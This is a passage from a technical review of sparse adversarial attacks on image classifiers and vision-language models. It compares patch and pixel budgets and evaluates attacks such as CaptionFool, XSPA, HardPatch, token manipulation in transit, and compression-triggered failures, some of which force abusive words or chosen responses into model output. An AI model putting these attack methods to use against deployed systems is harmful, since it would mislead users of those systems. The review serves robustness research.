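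Anyone replicating the attack would have to start almost from scratch, because Parekh withheld the code and the finished perturbations to prevent misuse. The preprint includes the steps and most settings, but no numerical limit on how far the colours may change. According to Parekh's web article, the paper is published at IntelliSys 2026, a conference whose proceedings Springer publishes, so it may have passed peer review. The preprint still looks unfinished, with wrong averages and the placeholder "Author" in place of several names in the reference list.

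## How does a budget of patches compare with a budget of pixels?

Seven image patches contain 1,792 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 1,792 pixels can do everything that an attacker limited to seven patches can. At equal perturbation strength, the best scattered-pixel attack is therefore at least as strong as the best attack on whole patches with the same total area. Some published results seem to contradict this. In Parekh's experiments, a scattered-pixel attack had to change 20 to 35% of the image to match what three to seven patches achieved with about 1%. This is probably because searches for scattered pixels often stop far short of the best possible attack.

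### Converting between the budgets

Changing k pixels in an image divided into 16×16 patches alters at least k/256 patches (rounded up), when the pixels fill one patch before starting the next, and at most k, when each pixel is in a different patch. In a 224×224 image, changing 256 pixels can therefore alter as few as one patch or as many as all 196.

Let R_patch(K) be the robust accuracy under the best attack on K patches, and R_pixel(k) the robust accuracy under the best attack on k pixels. Then

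$$R_{\text{pixel}}(256K)\;\le\;R_{\text{patch}}(K)\;\le\;R_{\text{pixel}}(K)$$

The left inequality holds because changing K patches changes at most 256K pixels. The right one holds because K pixels lie in at most K patches, so the patch attacker can copy the pixel attacker. Both hold for any model and any kind of attack, including targeted and universal ones, if the two attackers have the same goal and strength limit.

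In practice, nobody can compute the best attack on a large model. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches of 256 pixels each, but about 10^696 possible sets of 256 pixels, so the pixel attacker has more options but a much harder search. If a patch attack beats a pixel attack of the same size, the pixel search has missed at least one better solution, because the patch attack was also among its options.

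### The same 256 pixels, scattered or in one patch

Joshi and colleagues compared the two budgets on 300 ImageNet images. Their pixel attack works like their token attack, except that it ranks single pixels and changes the top 256 instead of one patch. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how many points lower it is under the pixel attack than under the token attack.

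| Model | No attack | One patch | 256 scattered pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 224 pixels | 88.70 | 13.62 | 5.98 | 7.64 |
| ViT, 384 pixels | 90.03 | 1.33 | 3.32 | −1.99 |
| DeiT | 85.71 | 17.27 | 4.65 | 12.62 |
| DeiT, distilled | 87.70 | 17.94 | 14.95 | 2.99 |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.72 | 26.91 | 5.98 | 20.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38 | 19.90 | 13.95 | 5.95 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71 | 49.50 | 23.59 | 25.91 |
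| Wide ResNet | 87.04 | 26.57 | 1.33 | 25.24 |

Scattered pixels do more damage than a single filled patch on seven of the eight models, as the inequality predicts. The gap ranges from 3 points on the distilled DeiT, which also learned from another network's answers, to 26 points on ResNet-101.

The order is reversed for the 384-pixel ViT, but the budgets in that row may be unequal. Joshi and colleagues allowed three patches, or 768 pixels, on this larger input. If they kept the pixel budget at 256, the inequality doesn't apply. If they scaled it in the same way, the pixel search must have missed better solutions. The two results differ by only about six images.

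When the attack changes scattered pixels, the plain ViT and DeiT have lower accuracy than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but the Wide ResNet has the lowest accuracy of all. This test therefore doesn't clearly separate transformers from ResNets, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are less robust here too.

### Spreading a fixed number of pixels over more patches

Fu and colleagues varied the two budgets independently. Their Sparse Patch-Fool attack gives every pixel in the permitted patches an adjustable score and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. The optimiser updates all the scores at each step, so a pixel that is currently unchanged can be selected later.

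The next table shows how robust accuracy (in per cent) varies with the number of patches the changed pixels may occupy, when the attacker may change 0.5% of the image (about 251 pixels) or 0.05% (about 25 pixels).

| Permitted patches | DeiT-small, 0.5% | ResNet-50, 0.5% | DeiT-small, 0.05% | ResNet-50, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89 | 24.00 | 68.99 | 57.01 |
| 2 | 6.29 | 13.66 | 67.15 | 51.80 |
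| 4 | 3.61 | 6.93 | 65.99 | 47.96 |
| 8 | 1.72 | 3.21 | 65.10 | 43.39 |
| 16 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 67.79 | 39.78 |
| 32 | 2.08 | 0.40 | 65.71 | 38.54 |
| 64 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 65.81 | 40.34 |
| 128 | 3.08 | 0.08 | 68.99 | 44.79 |
| All 196 | 3.57 | 0.16 | 68.39 | 49.20 |

With a budget of 251 pixels, DeiT-small's accuracy falls from 7.89% to 1.44% as the number of permitted patches grows from 1 to 16, then rises to 3.57% when the attacker may use the whole image. An ideal attacker would do at least as well with the whole image, because it could still keep all its pixels in the same 16 patches. A better search would therefore have succeeded on about 53 more of the 2,500 test images.

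The search loses far more effectiveness on ResNet-50 with 25 pixels, where accuracy rises from 38.54% with 32 permitted patches to 49.20% with all patches permitted, a difference of about 267 images. The lowest value in each column is therefore the best available estimate for an attacker who may place the pixels anywhere.

### Seven patches or 50,000 pixels

Parekh ran a universal version of Sparse Patch-Fool on BLIP with budgets of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 pixels out of 147,456. Six target terms appear in the results for both scattered pixels and whole patches: "balloon", "cake" and four abusive terms. Their average success rates match closely at every level:

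| Whole patches | Pixels in those patches | Success rate | Scattered pixels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 62% | 30,000 | 62% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 84% | 40,000 | 85% |
| 7 | 1,792 | 94% | 50,000 | 95% |

The scattered attack needed 28 to 39 times as many pixels for the same result. BLIP itself can't explain the difference, because an attacker allowed to change 50,000 pixels could copy the seven patches, leave the other 48,208 pixels unchanged and get the same success rate. Either the search missed such solutions, or the scattered attack had a tighter strength limit that ruled them out.

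Parekh gives no value for the strength limit of either attack, so the second explanation remains possible. Other settings also differed. The scattered attack ran for 200 steps instead of 150, used batches of 40 images instead of 15, and gave the attention term a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.005.

The attention term may also have helped less in the scattered attack. It rewards attention to the attacked patches, so in the seven-patch attack it could draw attention to those seven. The scattered attack could change pixels in every patch, and the total attention to all patches can hardly increase because each token's attention weights add up to 1. If Parekh's code counted every permitted patch as attacked, the term gave the optimiser almost no guidance.

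Parekh describes changing about 20% of the pixels as the minimum for reliable performance, but 20% is only the smallest budget in the results, and at that budget the attack put one of the abusive terms in just 6% of captions. A fairer test would start the pixel search from the finished seven-patch perturbation, keep the same strength limit, and measure how many pixels the attacker could leave out.

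### How pixel-sparse attacks search

The simplest pixel-sparse attacks rank pixels by saliency, a gradient-based estimate of how much each pixel affects the output. Papernot and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits and Joshi and colleagues' pixel attack both do this. The more recent GreedyPixel computes the ranking once on the clean image, then changes pixels one at a time in that order. As with ranking patches, the weakness is that gradients poorly predict the effect of large changes.

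*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, on five ImageNet models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was practically useless.

Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. It starts with k random pixels, replaces some of them at each step, and randomly sets each colour channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum. It keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and it swaps fewer pixels as the search continues. Misleading gradients can't harm this method, but it may waste thousands of attempts where a gradient would have helped.

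A third approach replaces the pixel count with a smooth function, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_{i}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

Here δ_i is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The attack lowers this sum together with the model's margin in favour of the correct class, and after each step it sets changes below a small threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise.

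Cinà and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that works instead of fixing a budget. They count colour values, so changing one pixel can count as three changes, which means their figures don't convert directly into pixel budgets. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a smoothed count to colour values, pixels or groups of pixels.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) keeps a fixed budget of k pixels and handles their colours and positions separately. The attack gives each pixel a proposed colour change and a score, updates both by gradient steps, then applies only the changes with the k highest scores. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores. One version adjusts only the colours of the selected pixels, while another also adjusts those of pixels it may select later. Neither is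 best on every model.

The same method can search for where to place a pattern, such as a row, a square or a letter. The attacker specifies the pattern, and each score then applies to one of its possible positions. Zhong and Liu let the pattern move one pixel at a time, but moving a 16 by 16 square in steps of 16 pixels would make this a patch-sparse attack on the model's grid.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents GRS, an attack that combines the last method's use of gradients with random search. GRS draws pixels at random, favouring those with promising gradients, and uses the sign of the gradient to set each new colour to its minimum or maximum. It keeps a change only if the model's actual loss improves. Without that check, the share of images classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

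### The newest results on a transformer

The same study tests these methods on XCiT-S12, a transformer with adversarial training against faint whole-image perturbations. With 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, the outcome on 1,000 ImageNet images depends heavily on the search:

| Attack with 50 pixels | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 58.6 |
| PGD₀, an earlier projected-gradient attack | 55.1 |
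| Sparse-RS | 40.3 |
| σ-zero | 37.2 |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 30.5 |
| Both versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS combined | 28.4 |
| GRS | 26.4 |
| GRS and the combination together | 23.4 |

In the combined rows, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every listed attack on it. The last row is lower than the one before it, so even GRS fails on some images that the older attacks break. With 100 pixels, accuracy under GRS is 14.5%.

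XCiT is more robust than the four convolutional networks in the comparison. GRS reduces their accuracy to between 3.3% and 7.7% with a budget of 50 pixels, although three of the four also had adversarial training against faint perturbations. However, XCiT is a poor stand-in for a plain vision transformer because its attention operates between feature channels instead of between image tokens, so these results don't change the patch counts for ViT and DeiT.

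Zhong and Liu's results show a much larger search failure. They trained a ResNet-34 on images with scattered adversarial pixels and measured 61.2% robust accuracy when their strongest combination of attacks could change 200 scattered pixels. Robust accuracy fell to 10.0% when the attacker could change two squares of 10 by 10 pixels. Clean accuracy is 86.2% in both tests, so this is apparently the same network. Two such squares contain at most 200 pixels and so fit within the scattered-pixel budget, which means the best attack with that budget must leave robust accuracy at about 10% or less.

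Changing the two squares is one way to change 200 pixels, so the network was never robust to 200 changed pixels. The search didn't find the most damaging ones. Zhong and Liu instead take the lower figure as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar types of perturbation.

GRS doesn't fully solve this problem. On a similarly trained network for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, changing 20 pixels with GRS leaves accuracy at 58.0%. Zhong and Liu reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 46.7% by changing two 3-by-3 squares, a total of 18 pixels. Training against a gradient-based attack can make a model's gradients misleading without removing its weaknesses, and on this network the gradient tended to rank pixels useful to an attack below useless ones.

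### Density changes which model is weaker

When an attacker changes only a few pixels in a patch, DeiT-small withstands the attack better than ResNet-50. When the attacker changes most of the patch, the order reverses. These are the results of Fu and colleagues for one patch:

| Pixels changed | Perturbation density | DeiT-small (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 68.99 | 57.01 |
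| 50 | 20% | 59.74 | 48.96 |
| 151 | 59% | 26.84 | 30.69 |
| 201 | 78% | 16.63 | 26.52 |
| 251 | 98% | 7.89 | 24.00 |

The reversal probably has to do with how a patch becomes a token. The model multiplies the patch's colour values by a matrix, so the changed pixels' contributions to the token add up. If the attacker aligns them, the token moves roughly in proportion to the density of changed pixels times the strength of the change. But the token's attention weight grows exponentially with its score. Suppose changing a whole patch raises its score by 8, which gives it 94% of the attention among 197 tokens. At half the density, the score would rise by 4 and the weight would be 22%. At a tenth, the weight would be 1.1%.

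This example is simplified, because the normalisation before each attention layer weakens the proportional relationship. It also can't explain why DeiT-small is easier to fool when the attacker spreads 251 pixels over 16 patches instead of putting them all in one. In that case, choosing the most useful pixels in each patch may matter more than capturing attention with a single token.

Density alone doesn't determine which model is weaker, though Fu and colleagues identify it as a key factor. At a density of 20% in one patch, DeiT-small keeps about 11 points more accuracy than ResNet-50. At the same density in four patches, it keeps 7.57%, slightly less than ResNet-50's 9.46%. The result also depends on which models are compared. With 201 pixels changed in one patch, DeiT-B still keeps more accuracy than ResNet-152, at 32.13% compared with 25.12%.

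Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shrank the squares that the attacker could change. Against squares smaller than an image patch, the transformers were about as robust as the ResNets or more so, but they fell behind as the squares approached the size of a patch.

### Strength has a similar effect

In Mild Patch-Fool, Fu and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel of a patch but limit how far each colour value may move. With one patch, the robust accuracies in per cent are:

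| Limit per colour value | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| 16/255 | 60.62 | 43.71 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| 64/255 | 30.77 | 29.17 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| None | 6.25 | 24.00 |

ResNet-50's accuracy drops little further once the limit exceeds 64/255, while DeiT-small's continues to fall steeply. With more patches, DeiT-small falls behind ResNet-50 at a lower limit. With four patches, it is still slightly more accurate at 16/255 (7.25% versus 5.85%) but less accurate at 32/255 (0.64% versus 2.44%).

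Fu and colleagues also limited the total strength of the changes across all attacked patches, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. When this limit is tight, spreading the changes over several patches is much more effective. At a limit of 4, DeiT-small's accuracy is 22.84% if the attacker uses one patch and 0.28% if they use four.

Joshi and colleagues tested faint changes and found DeiT weaker than ResNet-50, while Fu and colleagues found the reverse. With five patches and a stated limit of 1/255, Joshi and colleagues report that DeiT keeps 6.31% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 31.22%. With four patches and a limit of 8/255, Fu and colleagues report 28.33% for DeiT-small and 15.02% for ResNet-50. DeiT's lower accuracy under the tighter limit is hard to explain, since one more patch would implausibly have to outweigh an eightfold reduction in strength. Joshi and colleagues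 give the limit as 1/255 in their results but 8/255 in their set-up, so the limit they actually used is uncertain.

A larger area can also make up for a weaker perturbation on a convolutional network. Zhong and Liu attacked a normally trained ResNet-34 with an "A"-shaped perturbation covering 1,747 pixels, almost the area of seven image patches. It reduced robust accuracy to 2.0% at a limit of 8/255. A 208-pixel circle reduced it to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at 64/255.

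### What each budget captures

A pixel budget limits the area an attacker changes, while a patch budget limits how many tokens the attacker changes directly. In an example from *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022), changing 78 pixels makes a classifier label a traffic light a "street sign". Those pixels would fill less than a third of one image patch, but they could fall in up to 78 different patches. A seven-patch limit would rule out this attack if the pixels fell in more than seven patches, even though it allows 23 times as many pixels to change.

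Vo and colleagues needed only the model's final answer to find such pixels. Their attack copies colours from a photograph of the target class, so it searches only for positions. It repeatedly combines and mutates lists of pixels and keeps the better ones.

Scattered pixels suit an attacker who can edit the image file directly. Joshi and colleagues consider them less practical than patches because they may lie anywhere in the image, which makes them hard to reproduce on a real object. Zhong and Liu give broken pixels on an LED screen as a physical example, but an attacker would need to control which ones fail. A contiguous region is easier to print as a sticker, though several patches are still difficult to place because each must line up with the model's grid.

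Neither budget measures how visible a change is. An image patch with unrestricted colours usually looks like a small square of noise, and one white pixel on a dark background can also stand out. To keep a change inconspicuous, the attacker also has to limit the change's strength, as *XSPA* (2026) does with an X-shaped pattern of pixels.

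## Does a small part of the image still control current vision-language models?

In studies from 2026, changing 1% to 8% of an image still made vision-language models give wrong captions and answers. The evidence that such a small change can control what a model writes is weaker, because it comes either from attacks with full access to the model or from studies with loose measures of success. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025.

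### Wrong captions from 1% of the pixels

The attack in *XSPA* changes 1,532 pixels on two crossing diagonal lines, or 1.04% of a 384 by 384 pixel image. These pixels are spread over many patches. If the lines run from corner to corner, they cross at least 28 of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid.

The attacker has full access to a CLIP image encoder but doesn't use the models under test. The attack moves the encoder's output towards texts about a chosen wrong category and away from texts about what the image shows. The researchers then gave the altered images to six vision-language models, and GPT-4 scored how well the captions and answers fitted the originals. The table gives these scores out of 100, before and after the attack.

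| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 46.40 | 68.00 | 47.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 44.20 | 64.00 | 48.87 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 11.60 | 45.00 | 14.29 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L encoder | 75.10 | 21.90 | 63.00 | 18.75 |
| BLIP-2, standard encoder | 74.96 | 59.00 | 54.00 | 19.78 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 | 40.90 | 68.00 | 44.67 |

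The scores for answers are more reliable than those for captions. When GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the same 60 answers from LLaVA-1.5, they agreed on 93%. On 60 captions their scores correlated at only 0.58, and GPT-4 gave about 3.3 points more on a 30-point scale. There were no human ratings to show which judge was right. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain drops of 30 to 60 points, but it could change the order of the models.

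All these scores count any departure from the correct description. A stricter test measured how often the models named the attacker's target category, using 214 images for which they hadn't already given the target in their caption or answers. The CLIP encoder chose the target category on 177 of them (83%), but BLIP-2 named it in none of its captions. LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one of the attacker's chosen answers on nine images.

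With no successes on 214 images, the true success rate is very likely below 2%, whereas CaptionFool put a chosen word in about 94% of BLIP's captions by changing a similar share of the image. The main difference is probably that Parekh had access to the captioning model and optimised on it directly. Attacking the encoder harder doesn't make up for that. Choosing the 1,532 pixels by gradient instead of along the X made the encoder pick the target on 203 of the 214 images, but BLIP-2 still never named it.

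The fixed shape lowers the attack's success rate. Over all 300 test images, the X reached the chosen class in 83.4% of cases, compared with 94.4% for the gradient-chosen pixels. The X is also visible, although the paper's title calls it imperceptible. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of clean images at 3.65 out of 4 and that of the attacked ones at 2.71 to 2.89.

### One to four squares, using only the model's answers

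*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* presents HardPatch, an attack that fills squares of the image with noise one at a time and measures its progress using only the model's text output. The squares come from a 7 by 7 grid laid over the image, not from the model's own patch grid. One square covers 2.0% of the image, and four cover 8.2%.

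This budget is much larger when counted in image patches. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 24 rows of 24 patches, so on a square image each HardPatch square overlaps 16 to 25 patches, and four squares together overlap 49 to 100.

The study tests four models with different numbers of squares. The attacker's target text was "Unknown", and the next table gives the average similarity between that text and the models' captions, measured with a CLIP text encoder.

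| Squares allowed | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.436 | 0.451 | 0.479 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.665 | 0.634 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.841 | 0.803 |

More squares clearly bring the captions closer to the target, but these figures are average similarities, not success rates. The paper counts a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target exactly, which would score 1. Ordinary captions already score 0.44 to 0.51. An average of 0.83 could mean that most captions are "Unknown" and a few aren't, or that most are only close in meaning.

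The attack also stops adding squares once the similarity exceeds 0.8, so the averages settle just above that value. This rule may explain the small gain from the fourth square, which doesn't show that the models have no further weakness. On commercial models, the average similarity was below the 0.8 threshold, at 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5.

Choosing the right squares helped more than it did with vision transformer classifiers, where ranking the patches gained only one to three points. HardPatch blacks out each square separately and starts with the one whose removal changes the answer most. Two well-chosen squares gave an average caption similarity of 0.72 across the four models, compared with 0.69 for four squares in random order. One explanation is that an attacker without gradients fills the squares less effectively, so a good location matters more.

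The noise is essential. In a control test that only blacked out the squares, similarity to the target stayed between 0.46 and 0.48, so hiding part of the image can't explain the result. The strength of the noise is less clear. The paper states a limit of 16/255 per colour value for most experiments, but the noise replaces a square's original content, which can change the colour values by far more than that.

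The reported number of queries is also doubtful. The attack tests 200 random variations of the noise at each step and takes 100 steps per square, which comes to 20,000 queries for one square, but the paper reports about 150 for the whole attack. Either the experiments used much smaller settings than the paper states, or the reported count is too low by a factor of more than 100.

### Altering tokens without touching the image

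In some vision-language systems, a phone or camera turns the image into tokens and a server runs the language model on them. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* considers an attacker who intercepts the tokens on their way to the server and changes a limited number of them. This is similar to a patch-sparse attack, which changes a limited number of patches, except that the attacker never changes the image itself.

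The study covers six models from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families, both released in 2025. The attacker has no access to the models and aims only to make them answer incorrectly. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, after the attacker altered a random 10% of the tokens in one of four ways.

| Model | No attack | Shuffled | Set to zero | Noise added | Sign reversed |
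|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 76.39 | 74.14 | 49.77 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 79.56 | 24.69 | 62.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 87.77 | 88.31 | 32.43 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 79.56 | 80.03 | 78.25 | 27.24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 81.03 | 81.42 | 80.11 | 79.72 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 85.75 | 86.53 | 86.15 | 86.46 |

Reversing the sign of every entry in a token reverses its direction but keeps its length. This destroys the accuracy of all three Qwen models but hardly affects the two larger InternVL models. Even with half the tokens reversed, InternVL3.5-38B answers 74.85% of the questions correctly.

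Qwen's results are too low to be explained by misreading the image alone. With every token set to zero, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still has 13.31% accuracy and the InternVL models have 16% to 19%, presumably by guessing. Reversing only a tenth of the tokens lowers Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy to 0.23%. The reversed tokens are probably so unlike what the language model was trained on that it stops producing usable answers.

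Using optimisation to choose which tokens to alter strengthened the attack less than changing how they were altered. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 19.8% with randomly chosen tokens and 15.0% with tokens chosen by optimisation. The effect was much larger in one case, InternVL3.5-38B on HallusionBench (a test of visual illusions and false claims about images), where accuracy fell from 73.40% to 52.31%.

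An attacker who can change only pixels may be unable to reproduce any of these results, because the image encoder may never output a reversed token. Changing 10% of these tokens is also not equivalent to changing 10% of the image patches, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

### Few patches changed, few tokens responsible

An attack that faintly changes the whole image can also depend on only a few vision tokens. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied images that make a model output a response chosen by the attacker. They set a short run of consecutive vision tokens to zero, tested whether the attack still worked, and then moved the run along the sequence. The attack still worked at most positions and failed only in a few narrow stretches.

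They then used gradients to find the most influential 5% of tokens and set only those to zero. The next table shows how often, in per cent, the attack produced the chosen kind of response, averaged over five goals such as making the model leak private information or refuse to answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

| Model | All tokens intact | 5% set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 90.54 | 0.00 |
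| Phi-3-Vision | 99.09 | 1.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.64 | 1.27 |

The attack clearly needs those tokens, but changing only them might not be enough, although Zhang and colleagues write as if a sparse subset could be. Suppose an attack succeeds if its total effect on the output exceeds 10. Of 576 tokens, 29 contribute 0.3 each and the other 547 contribute 0.01 each. Together they contribute 14.17, so the attack succeeds. It fails without the 29 tokens, because the rest contribute only 5.47, but it also fails if only those 29 are changed, because they contribute only 8.7.

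| Tokens that carry the attack | Total push | Succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 14.2 | Yes |
| All except the strongest 29 | 5.5 | No |
| Only the strongest 29 | 8.7 | No |

Removing the 29 tokens stops the attack, but those tokens alone wouldn't be enough for it to succeed. One could test this by keeping their attacked values and replacing all other tokens with those from the clean image.

Even that test would not give a patch count, because each token that leaves the encoder contains information from the whole image. The pixels that make a token harmful may lie anywhere in the image, and a single changed patch can affect many tokens. The number of tokens through which the attack affects the language model therefore does not show how many patches the attacker changed.

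The effect isn't always fully concentrated. When the attacker's text began with the same word the model would have used anyway, the attack still succeeded 24.55% of the time after the masking. The influential tokens are harder to find in that situation, so the figure may reflect the difficulty of finding them more than how widely the effect is spread.

The same study also contains direct evidence that a small region can control a model's text. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that changes only a fixed square of 80 by 80 pixels, apparently on Qwen2-VL. Without a defence, the model output the attacker's exact string in every test. Requiring an exact match is stricter than CaptionFool's criterion, which seems to require only one word. However, the square has the area of 25 image patches of the usual size, and the attacker optimised this one image to work with different questions. CaptionFool's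 seven patches had to work on photographs the attacker had never seen.

When the square could appear anywhere in the image, it had to be much larger and worked less reliably. A moving square of 320 by 320 pixels produced the string in 48.18% of tests, and one of 400 by 400 pixels did so in 9.09%. A larger square should make the attack easier, so the optimisation probably failed in the second case.

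Patches can also mislead models that turn images into robot movements, such as π0 in *DRIFT*. The paper's attention figures come from a single failed grasp and aren't success rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages for text.

### When the model discards most of its tokens

Vision tokens make up much of a vision-language model's input, so many systems now compress them. A compressor keeps the tokens that seem most informative, often those that receive the most attention in the image encoder, or merges similar ones. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses 576 vision tokens, and a compressor may leave only 64 or 16.

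If the compressor discards the token of an attacked patch, the patch can affect the output only through what it passed to other tokens inside the encoder. If the compressor keeps the token, the token's influence may grow because fewer tokens remain. With equal attention weights, one token out of 576 contributes 0.17% of the average, while one out of 16 contributes 6.25%. An attacker who designs a patch to draw attention may not need to do anything more to keep its token, because the compressor selects tokens that draw attention.

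An attacker can instead try to remove useful tokens from the selection. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* with a faint change to the whole image, at most 2/255 per colour value. They want the model to answer correctly with all its tokens but wrongly after compression, so that ordinary testing misses the problem.

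The attacker needs only the gradients of the image encoder. The attack first selects the set M of 64 tokens that receive the most attention from the class token on the clean image. It then minimises

$$L=\sum_{i\in M}s_i+\lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i\in M}\cos\left(h_i,h_i^{\text{clean}}\right)\right)$$

Here s_i is the attention that token i receives, and h_i is its vector under attack. The first term makes the important tokens look unimportant to the compressor. The second keeps their vectors pointing in the original direction, so that the language model can still use them if they reach it. The cosine is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. The weight λ balances the two terms and is set to 1.

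Yan and colleagues tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with four compressors and four sets of 1,000 questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image. With all 576 tokens, the attack lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, from 93.2% to 89.7%. The gap between clean and attacked images grew to 9.3 points with 64 tokens and 15.6 points with 16.

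At the smallest setting, 16 tokens, compression alone does more damage than the attack, reducing accuracy on clean images to about 58%. To separate the two effects, Yan and colleagues set the number of tokens for each compressor so that clean accuracy stayed at or above 80% of its original value. They counted only cases in which the model was right on the clean image before and after compression, and right on the attacked image before compression. In 22.1% of these cases, the model got the attacked image wrong after compression.

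The attack's effect depends heavily on the compressor. On questions about text in images, with 192 tokens left, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points with three of the compressors and by 24 points with the fourth, PruMerge. In these tests, Yan and colleagues refilled all 576 positions with copies of the remaining tokens after compression, whereas a real system would usually pass on the shorter sequence.

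CAGE, an earlier attack in their comparison, takes the opposite approach and corrupts the tokens that are likely to survive. It is the stronger attack, causing errors after compression in 43.1% of the cases counted, but it is also much easier to notice because it reduced average accuracy to 34.4% even when the model kept all tokens.

A patch-sparse attacker would struggle to displace many tokens. In a single attention head, raising one patch's score lowers all the other weights by the same factor, so the other tokens keep their order and the patch takes only one place. Seven attacked patches could fill seven of 16 places but only seven of 192. To displace more tokens, the attacker would have to change how the remaining tokens rank against each other, for instance through earlier layers. None of these studies tested a patch-sparse attack on a model with compression.

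### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main results together with what the attacker changed, knew and wanted.

| Attack | Models | Part changed | Access | Goal | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XSPA* | Six, including LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 | 1.04% of pixels | A CLIP encoder | Any error | GPT-4 score for captions | 16 to 59 points lower |
| *XSPA* | BLIP-2 | 1.04% of pixels | A CLIP encoder | Chosen category | Category named in caption | 0 of 214 |
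| HardPatch | BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | Up to 8.2% of the area | Answers only | Chosen text | Average similarity of captions | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Token manipulation, sign reversed | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 | 10% of tokens, no pixels | Tokens in transit | Any error | Accuracy on MMBench | 0.5 to 88 points lower |
| Whole-image attack in Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-Vision, LLaVA-1.5 | All pixels, faintly | White-box | Chosen response | Verdict of GPT-4o-mini | 91% to 99.6% |
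| Fixed square in Zhang and colleagues | Apparently Qwen2-VL | 80 by 80 pixels | White-box | Chosen string | Exact match | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | All pixels, by up to 2/255 | Image encoder | Error only after compression | Share of cases still correct without it | 22.1% |

Results can be compared mainly within a single study. *XSPA* used the same method to cause any error and to force a chosen category, and only the first goal carried over to captioning models. The token study applied identical alterations to both model families, so we can conclude that InternVL3.5 is more robust to them than Qwen2.5-VL. But we can't rank the attacks by the share of the image they need, even on LLaVA-1.5, because the four studies (of five) that include it each measure success differently.

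None of the five studies varies the number of image patches on a recent model as CaptionFool did on BLIP. HardPatch comes closest, but its squares each span many patches and its four models date from 2023. The token study covers newer models and raises the share of altered tokens in steps from 10% to 100%, but it does not change the image. A direct test would run a white-box attack on a model such as Qwen2.5-VL with one, three, five and seven patches, and count how often a chosen word appears in the output only after the attack.

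## What must the attacker know, and how exactly must the patches be placed?

Attackers can change the fewest patches when they have the model's weights and the particular image, and know each patch's exact position relative to the model's grid. Without the weights, changing one patch still fools some models on many images, but less reliably. Aligning the patches with the grid helps, but knowing their position relative to the grid before computing them helps far more. Most of these conditions are easy to meet when editing an image file but hard to meet with a printed sticker.

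### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues optimised single patches on the grid, then moved them without changing their colours. The table compares the fooling rates (in per cent) after each move with those from their main experiment, in which the patch stayed in place.

| Shift | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
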